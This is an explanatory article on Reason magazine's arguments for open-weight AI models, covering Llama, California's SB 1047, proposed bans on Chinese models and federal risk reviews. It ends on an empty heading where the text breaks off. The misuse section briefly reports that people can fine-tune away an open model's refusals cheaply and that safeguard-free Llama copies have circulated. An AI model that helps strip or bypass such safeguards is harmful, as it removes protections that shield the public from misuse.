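# Reason magazine's defense of open-source and open-weight AI models

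## Open-weight models, the case against them, and Reason

Writers for Reason, an American libertarian magazine, argue that developers should be free to publish the weights of AI models and that anyone should be free to run them. They have made this argument in disputes over California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, proposals in 2025 and 2026 to bar Americans from using Chinese models, and the demand in 2026 for mandatory safety testing before a model's release.

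### Weights, and what a download gives

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. The developer sets them during training, and they determine how the model turns a user's prompt into a response. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its servers, and users reach the model only through a service such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

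Users who have the file can run the model on their own computers, so a law firm or a hospital can use it without sending client letters or patient records to an outside company. Researchers can examine the model's inner workings, and anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune it, which means training it further to change what it does. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, give the example of an engineer who retrains a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics so that it writes in that style. OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune its models, but on OpenAI's servers and under OpenAI's rules about the material. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer withdraws it, whereas users of a closed model would lose access.

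Weights alone do not let an outsider rebuild the model. Nobel and colleagues argue that no engineer outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into its successor, because Meta kept the training data private. They compare the weights to a baked cake, whose ingredients nobody can confidently work out.

For this reason, a model must come with more than its weights to be "open-source" in the strict sense. In an August 2026 newsletter for Reason, Liz Wolfe used a scale from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The scale runs from closed models, through open-weight models, to open-source models, whose developers publish the weights, the training code and information about the training data. Few developers publish all of this. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the standard definition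 requires, although a Swiss public consortium has published the weights, data and code of a national model. Everyday usage blurs the distinction, and Reason's writers often say "open-source" when they mean open-weight.

### Llama

The best-known American example is Llama, a family of models from Meta, the owner of Facebook. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Meta offered the first version, in February 2023, only to researchers who applied for access, and that within weeks somebody leaked the whole model online. Meta sent takedown requests to the sites that carried it, but copies spread anyway. Demand from developers surprised Meta's leaders, and on July 18, 2023 they released Llama 2, free for research and commercial use. Llama 3 followed in April and July 2024, and its largest version matched or beat the best closed models on several benchmarks.

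Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for openness in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source Is the Path Forward*. Linux, an open-source operating system, had displaced many closed rivals and now runs most of the world's servers, and he expected Meta's Llama models to overtake closed models in the same way. He also argued that open models would be safer than closed ones, and Time reported that he considered most fears of misuse unfounded. He acknowledged that openness served Meta's interests. Apple and Google had long constrained Meta's products through their app stores, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI as well. He wrote that giving Llama away cost Meta little because its business did not depend on selling access to models. His reasoning applies less to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose businesses do depend on selling access.

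Nobel and colleagues accept part of the comparison with Linux. Outsiders can probe an open-weight model for flaws and publish what they find, which is harder with a closed model. But Linux improves because thousands of contributors send changes back into a common code base. Contributors can't do that with weights because nobody can predict well enough how a given change will affect the model's behavior. An outsider who finds a deep flaw in Llama may have to ask Meta to fix it, much as an OpenAI customer would ask OpenAI.

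Critics also deny that Llama is open source. Nobel and colleagues compared the Llama 3.2 licence with the Open Source Definition, the standard that the Open Source Initiative maintains for software. The licence meets the requirements on redistribution and derived works. It fails others because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence from Meta, forbids certain uses although the Definition allows no discrimination between purposes, and changes its terms when somebody builds Llama into a product. Meta could fix these problems by redrafting the licence. The missing training data is a harder problem, because the Definition requires source code in the form that a programmer would prefer for making changes.

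In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative accused Meta of "polluting" the term "open source", and its head, Stefano Maffulli, complained in The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's beef with the open-source AI community* that Zuckerberg was "bullying the industry". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, answered that nobody owns the term and that only a handful of weak models would meet the Initiative's definition. The licence matters more than the label for an argument about the freedom to run models, because Llama's users have the model file but hold it on Meta's terms.

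Meta's commitment then wavered. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, connected this shift with Zuckerberg's concern about the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. It returned to open models on August 10, 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model. Chan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that Zuckerberg justified the change by the danger of a few companies or governments controlling advanced AI. Nolan (2026) noted in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's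 and Anthropic's, which may have given the company a commercial reason as well. These changes did not affect the copies of Llama that people had already downloaded.

### The objections: misuse and rivals

Critics who fear misuse worry about that permanence. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for users who try to get around the refusals. But somebody who has the weights can train the refusals away, run the model unmonitored and share copies. Matthew Petti's Reason article *China has become an excuse to crack down on AI freedom* (2026) quotes a 2026 statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote that open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones because guardrails and monitoring are so hard to apply, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn."

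It is well established that users can remove an open model's safeguards. Nobel and colleagues put the cost at less than $200, and by the time they wrote, developers had already circulated a version of Llama without safeguards. How much harm follows is disputed. After the 2023 leak, two US senators warned Zuckerberg about fraud, malware and harassment. By July 2024, critics in AI safety were citing deepfakes as harm already done and warning that worse could come. Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety work, took a narrower position. He told Goldman that he was not against open models, but "I don't think it's appropriate to keep releasing ever more powerful versions." His position is harder to rebut from experience, because Llama 2's harmlessness would be little evidence that a model many times as capable is safe.

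National-security hawks, the officials and commentators who want to restrict AI technology to weaken China or reduce dependence on it, worry about China's access to American models. An American developer who publishes weights gives them to China along with everyone else, and Reuters reported in November 2024 that China's army had built military applications on an early Llama model. The hawks also distrust Chinese models. Wolfe's newsletter notes that the Trump administration regards several of the companies that make them as risks to national security and intellectual property.

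The two halves of this objection conflict, because if American developers stop publishing weights, businesses that want a model they can run themselves will look to China for one. Some already do. Wolfe cites the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which said it was switching to Chinese models to cut costs. Petti reports that open-weight models account for around 80 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That figure leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it overstates open models' share of the whole market, but it shows strong demand among developers who shop around.

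### The 2024 federal review and the gap in 2026

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a report on models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, gathered 332 public comments and published the report on July 30, 2024. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) found too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be.

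NTIA reached this finding by asking about marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models and other existing technology. If a closed chatbot or a search engine gives a wrongdoer the same help, publishing the weights adds little risk. The test is sensible but very hard to apply. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency conceded that even with a perfect forecast of models' future capabilities, their marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" to quantify. It weighed the risks against benefits it considered real: more people can take part in AI research, a few large developers lose some of their hold on the market, and users can keep their data private.

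So NTIA recommended monitoring. It wanted the government to support research on particular models and their uses, encourage audits and disclosure (and compel them where appropriate), and set thresholds in advance so that officials could restrict access to a model if the risk rose. It also admitted that evidence of a serious risk might appear only after somebody had built or released a model that posed it. At that point the developer of a closed model can still shut off access, but the developer of an open one can't, so waiting for evidence is riskier for open weights than for most products.

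NTIA told the government to track, among other things, how long a capability takes to reach an open model after it first appears in a leading closed one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag with a common index of benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Raschka took an open-weight model's score and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached it.

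| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on December 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 days | 177 days |

The best Chinese model was about three months behind the closed frontier, and the best American one about six. The lag grows by a day for every day without a better open release, which is why Kimi's went from 64 days to 93 within a month. The lag has shown no steady trend over the longer run. The largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release. The research group Epoch AI, which uses a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

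Both sides can use these numbers. Three months is little time to prepare for a dangerous capability before it appears in open weights that nobody controls, though Raschka points out that developers may have had models this good in private for longer, which can give them more warning than the public. But the leading open model is Chinese, so barring American companies from publishing weights would not lengthen the three months.

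### Reason and its premises

Reason's motto is "Free Minds and Free Markets." Its publisher, the Reason Foundation, also issues policy commentary separate from the magazine's journalism. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence Archives* for June 2026 show the magazine's general line on AI. Ari Shtein argued for meeting data centers' electricity demand by producing more energy, without a moratorium. Elizabeth Nolan Brown asked whether readers trust the government to control AI, when Donald Trump wanted to give it a little more control and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to give it a lot more.

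Petti's November 2026 article states the magazine's premise on open weights most directly. Petti describes a coalition of China hawks and AI safety activists who want to "stamp out the freedom to choose", and presents them as successors to earlier opponents of open software: the officials who tried in the early 1990s to treat encryption as a military technology, and the Microsoft executive who in 2001 called open source an "intellectual-property destroyer." Petti mentions Meta only in passing, as one of the American companies that have released some of their models' weights. The encryption precedent is a fair warning about officials who overreach, but it does not answer the misuse objection, because that objection depends on what a model can help somebody do, and the history of encryption offers little evidence about that.

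Libertarians think that anyone who wants to restrict a freedom must justify doing so. NTIA left open whether to restrict open-weight models, but a libertarian will read "not yet justified" as a reason to leave developers alone.

Reason's writers also suspect the motives behind regulation. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* (2024), the economist Bruce Yandle applied his old theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. In the theory, Baptists backed bans on Sunday liquor sales out of conviction and bootleggers profited from the bans, and together they got the law passed. Yandle was criticizing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had been widely applauded for requesting regulation. Villasenor, whom Wolfe quotes with evident sympathy, similarly fears that if a handful of closed developers dominate, they may capture their regulators and keep newcomers out.

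The suspicion is reasonable, because closed developers would gain from rules that burdened their open competitors. But Meta had commercial reasons for openness, and so does the chipmaker Nvidia, which lobbied to keep open-weight AI legal and sells the hardware that runs it. These commercial motives don't show whether the safety claim is true.

The magazine also distrusts any new regulator. Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* criticizes effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar it gives away. According to the article, a faction of "doomsayers" within the movement had turned from philanthropy to lobbying for AI agencies with "utterly alarming" powers.

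## California's Senate Bill 1047 and liability for modified models

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. The California legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Reason and the Reason Foundation both attacked it as a threat to open-source AI. Legislators had amended the bill eight times by early July and amended it again in August, so some of the critics' claims were true of only some versions.

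### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models", those trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and computing power that cost more than $100 million. No model was that large at the time. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the most advanced models had needed about a tenth as much computing.

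Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a model acting with little human oversight. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted.

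The bill also required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The attorney general could sue a developer who broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million.

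The critics were reading earlier drafts of the bill. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 1047 is a troubling development for AI governance* describes a spring version, which also covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above the computing threshold. Reason's August article quotes the California Legislature's July 3 version, which differs from the final bill in several ways that matter to the dispute.

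| Provision | July 3 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Annual filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance |
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Attorney general and an existing agency, with a nine-member board |
| When a fine-tuner becomes a developer | At 3 × 10^25 operations | At 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million |
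| Model's link to the harm | Caused or enabled it | Caused or materially enabled it |
| Civil penalties | For any violation | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

The August amendments removed both the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* says that existing law on false documents would still have applied to the new compliance statements. Nathan Calvin, who wrote the overview, worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

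### Reason's argument from derivatives

Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* criticizes the bill for requiring developers to prevent critical harms from a covered model and its derivatives, meaning copies and modified versions of it. Developers who publish weights can't know who will download them or what those people will do, so Reason's writer concluded that the bill demanded "superhuman foresight". The bill also gave no concrete guidance about which safeguards would protect a developer from a lawsuit, so a company that tried to comply in good faith might still lose in court. The writer expected developers to keep their models closed as a result, which would hurt startups and American AI development generally.

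The writer quoted Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who also expected developers to stop releasing open-source models, and cited the NTIA report's advice against immediate restrictions. Brian Chau, executive director of the Alliance for the Future, attacked the bill in a second Reason article, *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, and warned of unintended consequences far beyond California.

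The August article describes rules for "developers of open-source models" without mentioning the thresholds. The July 3 version of the bill covered only very large models and treated open and closed ones alike. The bill addressed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and weapons that cause mass casualties, but the article mentions cyberattacks and weapons without those limits. It also presents "critical harms" as an additional, vaguer duty beyond the listed harms, although the list defines the term. Only the last item on the list, which covers other harms of comparable severity, is open-ended.

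The point about foresight is better, but the bill did not require a developer to predict what any particular stranger would do. The developer's safety protocol had to explain how its tests assessed the risks of later modification. A company could meet this requirement by having experts try to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes before release. The July 3 version specified that "reasonable assurance" did not mean certainty. The August amendments replaced that standard with "reasonable care," which Calvin calls the most common standard in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. A developer who tested carefully and still missed a risk would have had a defense.

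Even the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which thought well of the bill, doubted that developers could guarantee safety across so wide a range of modifications, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." The original developer stayed responsible for versions that other people had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing used to train the smallest covered model. Far less is enough to change how a model behaves. The committee cited leaked figures, which it thought roughly right, that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. OpenAI's models start to behave differently after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million. A change in behavior need not be dangerous, but removing a model's safeguards also takes little computing.

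Under the bill, people who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a model had no duties. But Reason was mainly worried about the company that publishes the weights, and the threshold did not relieve that company of any obligations.

Reason was also largely right that the bill left the safeguards undefined. The final text required courts to consider, among other things, whether a developer's protocol was inferior to those of developers with comparably powerful models. A company that publishes weights might do badly in that comparison, because closed developers can monitor their users. The state did not have to issue its guidance until January 1, 2027, a year after civil penalties became available. The bill also voided licence terms that would have passed the publisher's liability on to the people who downloaded the model.

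### Two fine-tunes and two disasters

Suppose a company publishes a covered model. One stranger spends $2 million fine-tuning it, and another spends $12 million. Attackers then use each version against a power grid, causing $600 million in damage each time.

Under the bill's final text, people who fine-tune someone else's model have no duties as developers unless they spend more than $10 million and use at least 3 × 10^25 operations. If a model modified below that threshold is used in an attack, prosecutors and victims can still pursue the attackers under other laws. The model's original publisher must test it before release, consider how people might modify it, and take reasonable care over safeguards. A publisher that did so is not liable merely because the attack happened. The attorney general can sue a careless publisher, but the publisher can respond that its model did not materially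 enable the attack, for instance because the attackers could have built a dangerous model from scratch just as easily.

The bill's final text defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this makes the $2 million version neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. Legislators probably did not intend this, since the July 3 version counted all fine-tuning below the computing threshold, and the bill required courts to interpret it liberally. Even on the literal reading, the publisher still had to take reasonable care that the original model would not materially enable a critical harm.

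Liability for the $12 million version depends on how much computing the money bought. If the second stranger used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, the result is a new covered model and the stranger is its developer, with every duty from the safety protocol to the audits. The publisher's duty regarding derivatives does not extend to that version, although the publisher's own tests should have addressed the possibility that somebody would build a dangerous covered model from its weights. If the stranger used fewer operations, the version is a derivative and the stranger has no duties under the bill. The publisher's liability then depends again on whether it took reasonable care.

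The bill's main threshold implies a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations. At that price, the stranger's $12 million would buy 1.2 × 10^25 operations, too few to cross the fine-tuning threshold, which would take $30 million. The same $12 million could cross it if computing were cheap enough.

### The Reason Foundation and the user's responsibility

The Reason Foundation objected to holding developers responsible for other people's crimes. It argued in a commentary that developers build general-purpose tools and can't foresee every use. If a terrorist group used drone-steering software to deliver weapons, for example, responsibility should lie with the people who intentionally misused it. The California Chamber of Commerce took the same position. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, made a similar argument in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, writing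 that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself.

This is a sensible rule for most misuse, but the bill left users liable under other laws and added a duty for developers, so the Foundation was wrong to suggest that it put "the entire burden" on developers. Punishing only the user also works poorly for harms this large, because someone who kills thousands of people can't compensate the victims, and prison may not deter a terrorist. Effective precautions before release, if they exist, might prevent the disaster. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that cosponsored the bill, argued in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* that makers of nearly every other product in America already face such liability.

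The Foundation next objected that developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers. That is true, but the bill did not require them to. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, by Scott Alexander, summarized a close reading of the spring text by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy. The shutdown duty applied to copies within a developer's "custody, control, or possession". Alexander admitted that the wording was a little ambiguous, but Wiener's office had confirmed the narrow reading. The July 3 version was loose again, because it applied the limit "controlled by a developer" to derivatives but not to the original model. The final text applied it to both.

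The Foundation argued that compliance would burden small firms and concentrate power in a few large ones. The spring version of the bill partly supported this argument, because it might have covered a cheap future model that matched the capabilities of an expensive earlier one. By June legislators had removed the capability test and required a training cost above $100 million, so the bill would no longer cover models that became cheap to train. Few small firms spend that much on one model. For those that do, Alexander guessed that safety testing would add less than 1 percent to the cost of training.

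The bill could still have hurt small firms indirectly, since many build on models that larger companies give away. In a June letter to Wiener, Meta warned that the bill would discourage the release of models like Llama. The August amendments did not settle this concern. Ben Brooks, who worked for Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, still feared that the bill would suppress open releases and hurt independent researchers and small businesses (*California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, 2024). Mozilla (2024) repeated its own warning after the bill passed.

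The Foundation gave a poor example of the work at risk, GPT-3, which it called an open-source model that developers adapt into chatbots and translation tools. GPT-3 was a closed model, and the bill would not have covered it anyway, since even the later GPT-4 fell below the threshold.

The Foundation also feared that officials would treat honest mistakes as perjury, punishable by up to four years in prison. Alexander, who is a doctor, replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie and that doctors routinely sign forms under the same penalty. Wiener rejected a similar claim by the startup incubator Y Combinator that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse.

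### The supporters' reply, the veto and SB 53

Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* quotes Wiener as saying, "My goal is not to shut down open source." Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, reports that Wiener cited the $10 million threshold and the provisions limited to models under a developer's control as answers to the open-source community. Both changes mostly helped people who build on open models and did less for those who publish them. Wiener also defended compulsory rules over AI companies' existing voluntary commitments, because nobody knew who would run those companies in a few years or what profit pressures they would face.

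Mowshowitz and Alexander thought critics had misrepresented the bill. They read it as allowing a company that had tested a model and found it incapable of catastrophic harm to publish the weights, which other people could then retrain freely. But Alexander accepted that the bill would eventually stop companies from publishing their best models, and he tentatively approved ("Sounds . . . good?"). Once a model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon, the company would have to show that its safeguards would last, which it can't do if anyone can retrain the weights.

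Reason's article doesn't answer this, because it never discusses a model that is that dangerous. The best reply would be that developers can't reliably tell such models from harmless ones in advance. A company unsure of its tests and of how a court would rule might then withhold many harmless models. It is hard to say how often that would have happened. Alexander offered to bet that Meta would not stop publishing models in the near term if the bill passed, but the bill was vetoed, so his prediction was never tested. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Markup that under the bill, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese open models have since taken the lead, although the bill never became law.

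Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill differed from Reason's argument against it. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) attributes the veto to concerns about which models the bill covered. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He accepted that the risks were real, as a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes. A law that met his first objection would have covered more models, which Reason did not want.

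After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) discusses Wiener's next bill in that context. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it legally protects employees who raise concerns. It does not forbid releasing a risky model, require a shutdown capability, or make developers take reasonable care over what others do with their weights.

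## Proposed bans on Chinese models, from DeepSeek to Kimi

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, describe it as comparable to o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. After R1, the debate over open weights, which had mostly concerned what American developers should be allowed to publish, also covered what Americans should be allowed to download.

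### DeepSeek and the chip controls

Jack Nicastro argued in Reason that American export controls had pushed DeepSeek toward cheaper methods. The controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Chinese companies had to find ways to build strong models with less computing power.

DeepSeek's account of its engineering partly supports this. The company trained V3, the base model for R1, on H800 chips, which Nvidia made for China as versions of its better chips with slower connections between them. DeepSeek's engineers wrote custom code to work around the slow connections. But any company would want some of their other efficiency gains, such as a design that uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights for each token. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money. The controls may have made DeepSeek more efficient and still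 held it back.

Many people took R1's low cost, which they put at $5.6 million, as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek calculated that figure for V3's final training run by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. The figure leaves out earlier research, failed experiments, salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1, whose cost DeepSeek later put at $294,000. Comparing $5.6 million with an American laboratory's whole budget therefore exaggerates DeepSeek's advantage.

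### Hawley's bill

Nine days after R1 came out, US Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. Starting 180 days after enactment, it would have banned the import of AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced in the People's Republic of China", and the export of American AI technology to China. Hawley's office said in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* that the bill would also bar American companies from doing joint AI research with Chinese companies and from investing in Chinese AI.

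The bill took its penalties from the 2018 export-control statute, which punishes willful violations with up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* pointed out that anyone who knowingly downloaded a DeepSeek model could face both. Civil penalties did not require willfulness.

That reading is natural because the bill counts software as technology, but the bill does not define "importation". Someone who had downloaded R1 before the deadline could apparently have kept running it, since the ban covered imports but not use. It is less clear whether the ban would have applied to someone who copied R1 from an American server after the deadline.

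Reason appears not to have published a response to the bill. Gupta and Reddie criticized it in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noting that the bill's definition of AI covered any software that uses computation to "interact with humans", which is nearly all software. Chinese engineers have also contributed code to PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building neural networks, so an American company could hardly have shown that its AI contained nothing Chinese.

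The export ban matters more for Reason's position. Gupta and Reddie argued that if an American published code and somebody in China downloaded it, the law would treat that as an export. Under that reading, it would have been a crime for Meta to post Llama. They thought the bill was unlikely to pass without heavy changes. In the spring of 2026, LegiList's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* still showed no action on the bill after its referral to the Judiciary Committee.

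### Kimi K3 and the return of the ban

The Chinese startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and released its weights on July 27, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, reported that even skeptics rated Kimi K3 "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026.

Parts of the Trump administration had already tried to restrict Chinese models. Axios's *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* described four attempts in 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, its register of foreign organizations that Americans may not supply without a license. Commerce also circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models. The National Security Agency and the White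 House cyber office considered a public warning. The White House considered an order that would have required American companies hosting Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four attempts, but some of those officials had left by July 2026.

In June, before K3 appeared, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. After K3 appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction Chinese developers of open models, according to SiliconANGLE. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that it "seems certain" that some Chinese companies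 would go on the Entity List.

A source told Axios that listing the companies would effectively cut off American access to their models. That is doubtful for weights already on the internet, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. Commerce listed Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025, but Wolfe's August newsletter in Reason quotes an Associated Press report that Mozilla's chief technology officer had been using Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to manage his calendar and email. Listing might still deter cautious businesses from using the models.

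On July 24 Nvidia published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with 24 other signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir. The signatories argued that open models lower costs, prevent lock-in to one supplier, and give defenders against cyberattacks the same tools as attackers. They also conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace. More than 230 companies and organizations later signed, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*.

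The letter never mentions China. Its signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", which would include a ban on Chinese models, but they mostly argued for building American ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. James (2026) observed in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that no signatory sold access to a closed frontier model of its own, so companies on both sides largely followed their commercial interests.

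No broad ban had come by mid-October, when Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had neither listed the model companies over the alleged copying of American models nor barred businesses from using their models. Congress had turned to restricting government purchasing instead. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill would keep specified Chinese models out of the Defense Department, along with any model substantially derived from them by fine-tuning, merging or copying outputs.

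In November, a new Commerce Department chip rule closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in data centers outside China, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

| Measure | Effect on a private American company that runs Chinese weights | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley's bill | Could not import new models | No action after referral, spring 2026 |
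| Entity List additions | Could still download, but not supply the developer without a license | Not imposed on the model companies by mid-October 2026 |
| White House order on hosting | Would have to guarantee security and accept liability if it hosted them | Dropped in 2025 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Could not sell software built on them to federal agencies | Introduced October 2026 |
| Defense bill, section 1651 | Could not supply them to the Defense Department | Proposed |
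| Commerce chip rule | None directly | Issued November 2026 |

The purchasing bills could also affect products sold to private customers. A company that sells to both banks and the Pentagon may not want to maintain two versions of its product. It may also be unable to prove that a model it found online was not derived from a Chinese one.

### Wolfe and Petti

In her August 17 newsletter for Reason, Liz Wolfe responded to a Reuters report that Washington, hoping to starve China of resources, would tell dozens of countries to choose between an American AI coalition and a Chinese one. Wolfe tentatively preferred competition. "Starving China of resources is one path, I guess," she wrote, but beating China "at their own game" might be a better one. She also noted that a crypto firm backed by the Trump family had a stake in the success of a Hong Kong venture offering 90 AI models, 43 of them from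 Chinese companies.

Villasenor, the Brookings scholar Wolfe quotes on the dangers of concentration, makes the argument in more detail in Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*. He writes that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and that American tariffs on Chinese electric cars have led to higher prices.

However, Washington could both deny China chips and encourage American companies to publish better models. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement of chip controls would raise America's lead in computing power from six times China's to twelve times in 2027. By 2030 the lead would be five to seventeen times, depending mostly on how many chips China could make itself. Denying China chips would therefore probably work for a while, which Wolfe doesn't consider in a brief remark on the subject. These figures don't justify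 stopping Americans from running Chinese models, because downloading a free model doesn't supply China with chips.

Matthew Petti's article of November 19 defends that freedom against what he sees as a coalition of hawks and safety activists, and uses the encryption dispute of the 1990s as a precedent. At the time, putting strong encryption software on the internet could count as illegal arms exporting. After the encryption program PGP spread abroad, prosecutors investigated its creator, Phil Zimmermann, for about three years and then dropped the case. By 2000 the government had lifted most of the restrictions on publicly available encryption code.

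Petti's comparison to the 1990s controls on encryption exports closely fits the export half of Hawley's bill, which would also have treated publishing as exporting. It fits a ban on Chinese models less well. Americans in the 1990s were always free to use strong encryption at home, so a rule against running a model on one's own machine would be more intrusive than those controls. But the controls failed partly because foreigners could write good encryption themselves, and a ban on imports would not fail for that reason.

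A ban would depend on controlling distribution within the United States. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the government could reach the websites that hold the files and the cloud companies that run them. That would stop most businesses from using the models, but not a determined person with a copy, as Meta found when it tried to take down the leaked Llama.

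### The hawks' reasons

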